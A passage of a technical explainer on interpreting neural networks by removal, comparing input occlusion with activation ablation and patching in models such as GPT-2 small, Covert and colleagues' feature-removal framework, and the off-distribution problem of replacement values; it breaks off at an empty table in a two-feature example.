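# Explaining neural networks by removal: input occlusion, activation ablation and the off-distribution problem

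## What does it mean to explain a network by deleting part of it?

A neural network is a function that chains together very many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A person can read every number in the network and still not know why it labels one photograph "dog" and another "wolf". One common way to find out is to remove something, run the network again and compare the outputs. Researchers in explainable AI mostly want to account for single predictions, and they remove parts of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability remove parts of the network itself, because they want to recover the algorithms inside it.

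Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the classic experiment on inputs. They wanted to know whether a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes located the object or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over each photograph and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class at each position. One photograph showed a pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network's top answer was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel, although the most active pattern detector in the network's fifth layer was responding to text on the car. In that picture, at least,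 how strongly a part of the network responded was a poor guide to how much the answer depended on it.

The second experiment deletes a component inside a language model. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and tiny by current standards, predicts the next word of a text. It has 144 attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for the interpretability library TransformerLens, runs the model on eight sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On average, the model's raw score for the right name is 3.55 higher than for the wrong one. The demo then sets the output of one head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), to zero at the last word of each sentence and runs the model again. The average difference falls to 2.92.

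Researchers can remove a network's attention heads one at a time, just as they can cover each position in a photograph with a grey square. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarizes the method as "remove the head and measure what changes" and reports that it takes one evaluation per head, or 144 for GPT-2 small.

### Layers, heads and scores

Both networks compute in layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. A *feature* here is one part of the input that an experimenter can remove, such as a patch of pixels, a word or a column of a table. (Much of the interpretability literature instead uses the word for something inside the network.) A *component* is one internal part that an experimenter can remove: a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of internal values. An *activation* is the value a component takes when the network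 runs on a given input. L9H9 is the same component whatever the input, but its activation changes with every sentence and every word.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back into it. The attention step in layer $i$ turns $x_i$, the stream on entry to that layer, into $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$, where $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the output of attention head $j$. The stream is therefore a running sum, and deleting a head removes one term from it.

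Even deleting a single attention head is easy to get wrong in code. Programs usually store the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then pass them through one matrix that mixes them together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to zero one head but applied the zeroing after the mixing, which removed a slice of every head's contribution. Huang compared it with a corrected version on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. The two versions' scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

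The network's final step converts the stream at the last token into *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to add up to one gives probabilities. For a sentence in which John and Mary visit a store and John then hands over some milk, the TransformerLens demo prints a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The *logit difference* is 2.74, and since $e^{2.74}$ is about 15, the model gives "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John". This measure ignores every other continuation, including "the", which has a slightly higher logit than "John" here. Silencing L9H9 lowered the typical odds of the right name over the wrong one from about 35 to 1 to about 19 to 1.

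In the *indirect object identification* (IOI) task, a language model must complete a sentence with the name of whichever of two people is not the subject of the last clause. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

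Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and earlier findings are available for comparison. It reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. The gap from 99.3% presumably comes from a difference in scoring, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still give some third word a higher probability than either.

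An *attribution* is a score for how much a feature or component contributed to an output. The simplest attribution is the drop, which for L9H9 is 3.55 − 2.92, or 0.63. *Occlusion* means covering a region of the input with a fixed value, as Zeiler and Fergus did. *Ablation* is the internal counterpart, which replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, such as zero.

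*Activation patching* also replaces an activation, but the replacement comes from a second input that the experimenter chooses. The demo pairs a clean prompt, in which John gives the milk and "Mary" is right, with a corrupted prompt that differs only in making Mary the giver. With the clean prompt's answer counted as correct, the clean runs average +3.55 and the corrupted runs −3.55. The demo runs the corrupted prompt, copies in one activation from the clean run and computes

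$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a logit difference. A result of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean answer in full. Copying the residual stream at the repeated name restores nearly everything in the early layers. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final word. Ablation, then, measures what the output loses when a component falls silent, while patching locates where the network carries the difference between two particular inputs.

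Researchers combine findings like these into claims about a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections thought to carry out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI. L9H9 is one of its "name movers", heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They tested the proposal by deleting the heads outside the circuit, replacing their activations with averages over similar sentences. The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

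### The method of difference

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 methods that explain a model by removing features and traced them to the method of difference, described by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. By this method, if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. Psychologists call the same reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, as when someone asks whether the milk would have boiled over if the phone had not rung.

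Covert and colleagues distinguish the causes of a network's output from causes in the world. If covering the snow in a photograph lowers the score for "wolf", then the snow influences the network, but we learn nothing about wolves themselves.

Mill expected little from the method in physiology. He doubted that two living bodies ever agree in all respects but one, and he thought that an investigator who separates the parts of an organism destroys the thing under study. The first doubt does not apply to a neural network, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same input twice and change only one number between the runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a network as a causal model, a set of variables each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A "hard intervention" replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant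 and leaves every other mechanism as it was. Painting pixels grey is a hard intervention on input variables, and holding a head at zero is one on internal variables. In either case the experimenter learns what output the network gives when those variables are set to those values, but it is harder to say whether this shows the effect of something's *absence*.

Biologists have long made the same kind of inference. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which zeroes the heads of language models one at a time, loosely compares the procedure to a genetic knockout, in which a biologist disables a gene to learn what it does. Neuroscientists use lesion studies, which go back to Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgery removed much of his medial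 temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in forming new memories. The strength of this inference is that it is causal, but the investigator cannot rule out that some earlier abnormality, such as unnoticed small strokes, contributed to the patient's deficit.

Artificial networks are much better subjects for lesion studies than brains, because a researcher can delete exactly one unit and observe all the others. Natural lesions in people do not follow the boundaries between brain areas, as *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* points out, and even surgical lesions in other primates vary in precision.

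Even a precise lesion can be hard to interpret. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses Grobstein's argument that damage in one place can alter a distant part of the nervous system, so that circuitry capable of producing a behaviour stops producing it. A lesion can therefore prove that the surviving circuitry is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that the lost tissue was necessary. The paper accepts this argument in many cases but makes an exception where the link between lesion and symptom is consistent over time and across individuals. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the same concern to a small network that played an arcade game. They lesioned every node and link, singly and in combination, because local damage has "unknown global consequences". Local damage also had wider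 effects in GPT-2 small, where silencing head L9H9 caused some later heads to change their outputs and compensate for much of the lost effect.

### Something has to fill the gap

Deleting an input feature or an activation from a neural network means replacing it with some other value. The first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, and no pixel value means "no pixel here". In later layers, leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero. The network processes the replacement value exactly as it would a real one. The resulting state may be unlike any that occurred in training, and training did not ensure that the network responds sensibly to such states. A drop in the score may therefore come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar state that replaced it, and the drop alone is not enough to determine which.

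An input or activation is usually called *off-distribution* if it is unlike those that occur when the network runs on the kind of data it was trained on. The problem is easy to see in image inputs, since few photographs of dogs have a flat grey square covering the face. Covert and colleagues define an explanation method by three choices, the first of which is how to remove features, and they concede that "it is not obvious how to do this".

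Ablation can also produce unnatural values inside a network, where they are harder to see than in an input. Huang notes that setting a head's contribution to exactly zero produces an activation the model never saw in training. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value and suggest that later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Suppose that one number in a head's output stays between 9 and 11 on all ordinary text, and that only the variation around 10 carries information about the sentence. Later layers have adapted to a value near 10. Setting the number to zero removes the variation, as intended, but also shifts what later layers receive by about 10, which could disrupt the model on any task.

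Li and Janson call the two causes "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that the original activation conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can happen in two ways. The replacement may make the network respond as it would to a different, ordinary input, for example by treating a grey square as a grey box. Or it may contradict information elsewhere in the network, making later activations incoherent. Only the second kind of spoofing takes the network off-distribution, but both kinds lower the score for reasons other than lost information.

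This problem affects some results more than others. The switch to "tennis ball" when the grey square covers the dog's face is fairly good evidence that the network was relying on the face. If the square had disrupted the network only because it was unfamiliar, there would be no particular reason for the prediction to switch to the other object in the photograph. The size of the fall in the "pomeranian" score is weaker evidence, because the square's unfamiliarity could account for some of it.

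Deleting other internal components in the same way helps test whether the damage comes from losing a particular component or from the unusual activations that deletion creates. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five heads it had singled out for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, cut the model's score by about 41 points, while zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6. If unusual activations alone caused the damage, zeroing any five heads should have lowered the score by about as much. However, the test is imperfect because zero is further from the ordinary output of some heads than of others, and a ranking built by zeroing heads will tend to favour those for which it is furthest.

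## Are occluding an input and ablating an activation the same operation?

Covering a dog's face in an image with a grey square and setting the output of head L9H9 to zero follow the same steps: overwrite one part of a computation, let the rest run and compare the outputs. If they are the same operation, what researchers have learned about one, including its faults, also applies to the other. Covert and colleagues defined the operation precisely for inputs. Nobody has done quite the same for components, but most of their framework can be applied inside a network, and the parts that are hard to apply there are informative.

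### Removal, behaviour and summary

Take a model $f$ with $d$ input features, and write $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ for the full set. For an input $x$, let $x_S$ stand for the values of the features in a subset $S$, and $x_{\bar S}$ for the values of all the others. Most models need all $d$ values before they can compute anything, so "the prediction from the features in $S$ alone" has no meaning until someone gives it one. Covert and colleagues do this with a *subset function* $F(x, S)$, which takes an input and a list of features to keep. It must satisfy one condition, invariance to the removed features:

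$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_S = x'_S$$

If two photographs are identical on every patch in $S$, $F$ must return the same output for both, however much they differ elsewhere. When nothing is missing, $F$ normally returns the same output as the original model, so $F(x, D) = f(x)$.

Choosing $F$ means choosing how to remove features. The simplest way is to put fixed values $r$ in their place, such as grey for pixels, which gives $F(x, S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. Another way is to average the model's output over values that the removed features take elsewhere in the data, so that $F(x, S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $X$ is a randomly drawn input. (Whether the drawn values should also fit the features that remain is a dispute of its own.)

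Some popular techniques fail the invariance condition. Blurring part of a photograph removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, visible enough to affect the output. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, has a version for tabular data that removes a column such as blood group by drawing a replacement from the values the row does not have. If two patients differ only in blood group, one A and the other O, the first never gets A as a replacement and the second never gets O. The model's average output can therefore differ between them even though blood group has supposedly been removed. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither technique fully removes a feature.

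They then write the behaviour to explain as a *set function* $u(S)$, which gives one number for each subset $S$ of features. For a single prediction, $u(S)$ can be the model's output $F(x, S)$, such as the probability of "pomeranian" given the patches in $S$. It can also be minus the model's error, $-\ell(F(x, S), y)$, where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a loss function. The average of this second quantity over a dataset measures how well the model performs with only the features in $S$. The choice of $u$ can reverse the sign of a feature's score. If a patch of snow pushes a network towards the wrong answer "wolf", the snow's score is positive when $u$ is the probability of "wolf" and negative when $u$ is minus the error.

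The set function still holds far too much for anyone to read. Twenty features have more than a million subsets. A method therefore needs a summary rule, which condenses $u$ into one score per feature or into a short list of important features. Occlusion uses the plainest rule, the drop from removing one feature:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

The reverse rule starts with nothing and adds one feature, which gives $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$. RISE, a method for images, covers many random sets of regions, typically half the picture at a time, and scores a region by the average of $u(S)$ over the sets $S$ that contain it. LIME also samples many subsets, but then fits weights $b_i$ whose sum approximates $u(S)$:

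$$\min_{b} \; \Omega(b) + \sum_{S} \pi(S) \Big( u(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i \Big)^2$$

Here $\pi(S)$ says how much each subset counts, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that usually pushes most of the weights to zero. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages what feature $i$ adds to every subset of the other features, with equal total weight for each size of subset:

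$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big)$$

Covert and colleagues use those three choices to specify all 26 methods they examine. The five below are among the best known. The permutation test, the only one of the five that describes a whole dataset, shuffles one column of a table across its rows and records how much the model's error rises.

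| Method | What replaces the removed features | Behaviour explained | Summary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Drop from removing one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Average over random subsets that contain the feature |
| LIME (images) | Default values, such as grey | One prediction | Weights of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Values drawn from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
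| Permutation test | Values drawn from the data | Average error on a dataset | Drop from removing one feature |

Occlusion and RISE have quite different reputations but differ only in the summary rule. The permutation test shares only its summary rule with occlusion. Covert and colleagues place the methods on a grid of 14 ways to remove features and eight summary rules, where they fill only 21 of the 112 positions. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, describes every empty position as a viable new method. In the longer version, Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the existing choices. This is decent evidence that the choices are independent of one another, and it suggests trying them on things other than inputs.

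### The same choices inside a network

Li and Janson write $M_A(x, a)$ for the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when component $A$ takes the value $a$ instead of its usual value $A(x)$. Computing it means running the network as normal up to $A$, replacing $A(x)$ with $a$, and running the rest as normal. Zero ablation is $M_A(x, 0)$. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average value over inputs $X'$ for the task, which gives $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$. *Resample ablation* uses the component's value on one other randomly drawn input, which gives $M_A(x, A(X'))$.

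The experiment on L9H9 fits Covert's notation. The features are the 144 head outputs at the last word, and $u(S)$ is GPT-2 small's average logit difference when every head outside $S$ is set to zero. The experiment computed $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{\text{L9H9}\})$, or 3.55 − 2.92, which applies occlusion's summary rule and replacement value to heads. The test of the 26-head IOI circuit also fits, with averages in place of zeros. It compared $u(S)$ for the circuit's heads with $u(D)$ to get 87%. Finding a circuit therefore resembles the methods that pick out a small set of input features sufficient for a prediction. One of these, minimal image representation, looks for the smallest $S$ with $u(S)$ above a chosen threshold.

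Occlusion and ablation resemble each other partly because, as Li and Janson point out, many of the ways to ablate a component first appeared in work on input features. They list zeros, means, added noise and random resampling for both. The published matches between summary rules come from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They pair SHAP with Neuron Shapley, which scores the neurons of a network, and LIME with COAR, which fits a linear model to the effects of ablation. The table below adds two matches based only on the definitions.

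| Removing input features | Removing components | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros: $f(x_S, 0)$ | Zero ablation: $M_A(x, 0)$ | Li and Janson |
| Default values: $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | Mean ablation: $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | Li and Janson, where the default is the mean |
| Sampling from the data: $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Resample ablation: $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | Li and Janson |
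| Blurring | Adding noise: $M_A(x, A(x) + \varepsilon)$ | Inference: both leave some information in place |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Neuron Shapley | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fitted linear model (LIME) | COAR | Zhang and colleagues |
| Smallest sufficient set of features | Circuit | Inference: both are a small $S$ with a high $u(S)$ |

The rows can overlap. Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as replacement with zeros, Li and Janson classify it as replacement with the mean, and Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. All three descriptions can be correct, because average grey becomes zero if a program subtracts the average pixel value from every image before the first layer. Inside a network there is usually no such subtraction, and a component's mean can be far from zero, so the choice between zero and the mean matters a great deal for attention heads, though it barely matters for photographs.

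The match between blurring and noise depends on Li and Janson's distinction between total and partial ablation. In *total ablation*, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation, the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Adding noise is partial ablation, because $A(x) + \varepsilon$ still contains $A(x)$, and a later layer can recover most of the original if the noise is small. Total ablation therefore serves much the same purpose for components as invariance does for features, which is to keep the deleted information from leaking back in. The boundary between blurring and noise is also not sharp, since Covert's table lists the image method Meaningful Perturbations under blurring and Li and Janson's review lists it under noise.

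Researchers still make these choices differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation.

### Scoring neurons with Shapley values and regression

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley formula to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image. Their set function $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy when only the filters in $S$ are working, with no retraining. Although they describe the other filters as "zeroed out", they use mean ablation, which fixes each removed filter's output at its average over a set of validation images. They chose this method because it leaves the average signal reaching the next layer unchanged.

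Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so fixing 20 filters at their averages is not enough by itself to disrupt the network. As with the random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, though, the comparison is imperfect, because the ranking will tend to favour filters whose outputs differ most from the replacement value.

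The position for this combination of default values and Shapley values is empty in Covert's grid. The behaviour explained also differs, since SHAP explains a single prediction and Ghorbani and Zou mostly explain accuracy over many images. SHAP and Neuron Shapley therefore share only one of the three choices, the summary rule.

COAR is closer to its counterpart. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, take one image, ablate a random set of components $C_j$, and record the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They repeat this many thousands of times and fit one weight per component:

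$$\min_{b,\, w} \; \sum_{j} \Big( f(x, C_j) - b - \sum_{i \notin C_j} w_i \Big)^2$$

where $f(x, C_j)$ is the recorded margin. This is LIME's formula without the penalty $\Omega$ and with equal weight for every sampled subset. The subsets are also all the same size. For ResNet-50, an image classifier that they divide into 22,720 filters, each run ablates 5% of the filters, and 100,000 runs supply the data for one image.

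Since the fitted weights are supposed to predict the effect of ablation, Shah and colleagues could test them on new random subsets. On ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. When they instead ablated filters one at a time and added up the individual effects, the correlation was only 0.34. So the choice of summary rule matters, and on this network occlusion's rule poorly predicts the effect of ablating about 1,100 filters at once. On a smaller network, the correlation for the fitted weights was 0.74 for subsets of the size used in fitting and 0.68 for subsets 50% larger.

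Accurate predictions do not establish what the weights mean. Under the heading "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues state that zeroing a component systematically shifts the network's activations off-distribution, and that COAR aims to predict the resulting change in output. A weight can therefore predict that change accurately while combining the effect of losing information with the effect of putting the network in an unfamiliar state. LIME's weights have the same ambiguity when they are fitted to images occluded with grey squares.

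COAR also differs slightly from ordinary ablation in how it removes a component. It sets the component's parameters (the numbers learned in training) to zero, whereas most ablation overwrites its activation. For a filter the results are similar, because a filter whose weights are all zero outputs zero at every position, apart from any constant the network adds afterwards. But setting parameters to zero cannot imitate mean or resample ablation, which need a particular non-zero output.

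### Two published attempts at a common theory

Zhang and colleagues go beyond the matches in the table and argue that attribution to input features, to training examples and to internal components is one problem. In each case, the task is to find a function that scores how much each part influenced an output. Three research communities have used the same three techniques for this, which are perturbing the parts, taking gradients and fitting linear approximations. For training examples, the counterpart of occlusion is to leave out one example, retrain the model and compare the results. This view is attractive in practice because gaps in the classification suggest new methods. Researchers have used second-order gradients for features and for training examples, but Zhang and colleagues list no such method for components.

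They also consider the objection that the three areas have separate aims and have done well by developing separately. They answer that shared methods can still inspire new work, which seems right but is a fairly modest defence. The classification establishes that the three areas share techniques, but not that a score means the same thing in each column. One of its placements shows why that difference matters.

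Zhang and colleagues class both occlusion and causal tracing, a form of activation patching, as direct perturbation. Causal tracing restores one clean activation to a corrupted run and scores how much of the clean output returns. If "corrupted" counts as "removed", this is the reverse of occlusion's rule, since it begins with everything removed and adds one part. In Covert's notation the patching fraction from the IOI demonstration becomes

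$$\frac{u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)}{u(D) - u(\varnothing)}$$

The two rules can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the right name, removing one changes little, but restoring one when both are missing repairs nearly all the damage.

Zhang and colleagues write that all three kinds of attribution require a lot of computation, give results that vary between runs, and lack a reliable way to evaluate scores. For features and components, one could add the off-distribution problem. It does not arise in the same way for training examples, because a network trained without one photograph is still an ordinary trained network, running on ordinary inputs with nothing overwritten.

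So far, the proposal has not changed how researchers divide the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a complementary programme outside its scope. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also treats input attribution as separate, though it grants that attribution can help locate inputs worth studying. Yet Sarpong and Commey's main conclusion, that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", applies to components too. They ask researchers to report the value function and reference values behind every attribution, and a report of an ablation is likewise incomplete without the replacement value.

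Geiger and colleagues reach a common theory from another direction. They ask when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one, and they call this relation *causal abstraction*. For ablation, the simple model needs only three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a switch that is 1 if the experimenter has ablated the component and 0 otherwise. Both $X$ and $Z$ point to $Y$:

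$$X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow Z$$

When $Z = 0$, the simple model's output is the same as the real network's. When $Z = 1$, its output is a degraded behaviour that the researcher must specify in advance. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component carries the concept "dog" in a captioning network. The degraded behaviour is then wrong captions for pictures of dogs and unchanged captions for everything else. The three-variable model is an exact abstraction of the network only if the ablated network behaves this way. Requiring the other captions to stay unchanged is useful because a network thrown into a strange state would probably get other captions wrong too.

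Testing a circuit involves the same three variables. $Z$ now indicates whether the experimenter has cut every connection outside the circuit, and the simple model predicts that the behaviour of interest will remain after the cut.

Input methods can be described with even fewer variables. LIME compares only inputs and outputs, so two variables, $X \rightarrow Y$, are enough.

In this theory, occlusion and ablation are both hard interventions, but they are performed on different variables and interpreted through different simple models. Neither simple model has a variable for the concept itself. In the captioning example, $Z$ represents whether "dog" is available to the network, but nothing in the model represents whether the picture contains a dog or what the network does with that fact. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can determine whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

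### Where the match breaks down

The two operations are the same at one place in a language model, but they differ deeper in the network. Before the first layer, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*. Overwriting the embedding of "Mary" removes a word from the input and also overwrites an internal value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the best-known noise method as adding noise to the input embeddings, although Li and Janson describe the same method as adding noise to components.

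Covert and colleagues' framework removes only inputs. They mention hidden layers only as something a method could explain, in the way that it explains a prediction. One could extend the framework by cutting the network at one layer, treating the activations at the cut as inputs, and treating the remaining layers as the model $f$. This works for a single layer if the cut includes everything the later layers receive, which in GPT-2 small means the residual stream as well as the heads. Ghorbani and Zou consider this approach and reject it for their purposes because it ignores interactions between neurons in different layers. A circuit such as the one for IOI spans many layers, so no single cut contains it.

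The meaning of $u(S)$ changes when the removable parts lie in several layers. Covering the dog's face doesn't change the pixels of the tennis ball, because pixels come from outside the network. Components are computed from the input and from one another, so ablating one can change the values of those downstream. Suppose that component $A_1$ has the value 3, that a later component computes $A_2 = 5 - A_1 = 2$, and that the output is $A_1 + A_2 = 5$. Setting $A_1$ to zero raises $A_2$ to 5, so the output is still 5. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ were pixels with the values 3 and 2, setting the first to zero would lower the output by 3.

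For inputs, $S$ is the set of features that keep their original values, but for components it is only the set that the experimenter has not overwritten. Real networks behave like the example often enough to affect results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that when later layers compensate for an ablation, the score comes from a network that has already partly offset the damage. In the example, an experimenter can avoid this by freezing $A_2$ at 2, but that puts the network in a state that its own computation would never produce.

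*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes a related problem in networks that label each item in a sequence. Some of these networks rescale their activations using statistics pooled over the whole sequence, which gives information a second route from one position to another. Ablating a component can also remove this shared route, and the effects of both removals are then attributed to the component.

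The dependence between components also undermines the standard remedy for unnatural inputs, which is to replace a grey square with something plausible given the rest of the picture. Li and Janson observe that a neuron's value can usually be almost recovered from the other neurons in its layer. A replacement that is plausible given those neurons would therefore be very nearly the original value and would remove nothing. Any replacement that does remove something produces a combination of activations that would almost never occur naturally. Li and Janson conclude that asking whether an internal intervention is off-distribution often makes no sense, since nearly all of them are, and that it is better to ask whether the replacement misleads later computation.

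The invariance condition has the same problem. It compares inputs that agree on everything kept and differ in what is removed. Two photographs can easily differ in only one patch, but two inputs that give the same values to every other neuron in a layer will hardly ever differ in the remaining one, so for neurons the condition would exclude almost nothing. This is presumably why Li and Janson constrain the replacement value instead.

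A researcher can delete tokens from a prompt without replacing them, because a language model accepts prompts of any length. Activations have no equivalent operation, since leaving out an attention head's contribution is the same as replacing it with zero. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the term "input ablation" for deleting tokens from a prompt, such as a hint that the answer to a question is B, and measuring how the model's output changes. The shortened prompt may sound odd, but a person can read it and judge how odd it is.

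The largest difference is that ablation can distinguish between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Every occlusion experiment gives the same result on both, whatever the replacement values, but ablation results can differ because one network may do in a single head what the other spreads over ten. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties that researchers want from feature attribution, meaning that models that compute the same function should get the same scores. This property would defeat the purpose of component attribution, which is to find out how a particular network computes its function.

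Ablation also produces a modified network that can run on any input, whereas occlusion changes a single input and leaves the network as it was. Shah and colleagues use this to edit models. They used COAR's scores to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters and set them to zero. Accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

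## What should stand in for a deleted input?

An experimenter can replace the same part of a photograph with a grey square, a blur or a computer-generated patch of lawn, and a network may respond differently to each. The score for that part then depends on the choice of replacement as well as on the network.

### Fixed values, blurring and infill

The simplest replacement is a fixed value such as zero, black or average grey. But a feature that already equals this value always gets an importance score of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. Covert and colleagues had this problem with a network that classifies handwritten digits, where they replaced pixels with zero, the value of the blank background. The gap at the top of a handwritten four distinguishes it from a nine, but every pixel in the gap scored zero because its value was already zero.

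No colour is safely neutral either. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of black to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. They point out that black is still arbitrary if the network adds constants to its sums or the experimenter covers only part of the picture.

Blurring avoids flat blocks of colour. The network's output becomes $f(x_S, (k * x)_{\bar S})$, where $k * x$ is the photograph after a filter $k$ has averaged each pixel with its neighbours. Large shapes remain visible. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs with a filter 21 pixels wide, they could still roughly make out what the pictures showed. If blurring a patch barely changes the output, the patch may be unimportant, or the blur may have left enough of it for the network to use.

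A *generative model*, a second network that produces realistic data, can fill the gap with something plausible that fits the rest of the picture, though this takes more computation. The experimenter draws a filling $\tilde x_{\bar S}$ from the model's learned distribution $p_G(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ and computes $f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S})$. Covert and colleagues report that Agarwal and Nguyen used this kind of infill in occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations, and that it improved all three on numerous measures.

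But the infill model's mistakes now affect the score, which also varies between samples. Even a perfect infill model can produce misleading scores. If the head is removed from a picture of a dog, a good model will fill in a dog's head. The classifier still outputs "pomeranian", so the head gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

### Draws from the data

An experimenter can also average the output over many replacements taken from real data. In *marginal* replacement, the removed features come from randomly chosen examples, whether or not they fit the features that remain. The combinations can therefore be impossible even though every value is real. In a table of patients, for example, a six-year-old could be given a forty-year history of smoking. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten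 digits, where combining some pixels of one digit with the rest of another produces a highly unrealistic image. Some methods draw each removed feature separately, or uniformly from its whole range, which also breaks the relations among the removed features. On the digits, Covert and colleagues found that both methods often gave noisy, low-quality explanations.

*Conditional* replacement draws only values that fit what remains:

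$$F(x, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

A perfect infill model supplies one draw from this distribution. The distribution is hard to estimate when the features are numerous or continuous, because no other example in the data will match the one under study on all the features it keeps. One approach is to train a *surrogate*, a second model that learns to reproduce the first model's outputs from incomplete inputs. Covert and colleagues tested surrogates on census data with only 12 features, few enough to train a separate model for every subset and use those models as a reference. The surrogate's explanations were closest to the reference on average, but were occasionally badly wrong.

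### A two-feature example

A tiny dataset makes the difference between these choices easy to see. Suppose the data contain only the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often, so the two features always agree. We want to explain the output at $x = (1,1)$, where $f(1,1) = 1$. Removing the second feature may require the value $c = f(1,0)$. The training data don't determine $c$, because they don't include $(1,0)$.

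| What replaces the second feature | Output after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|
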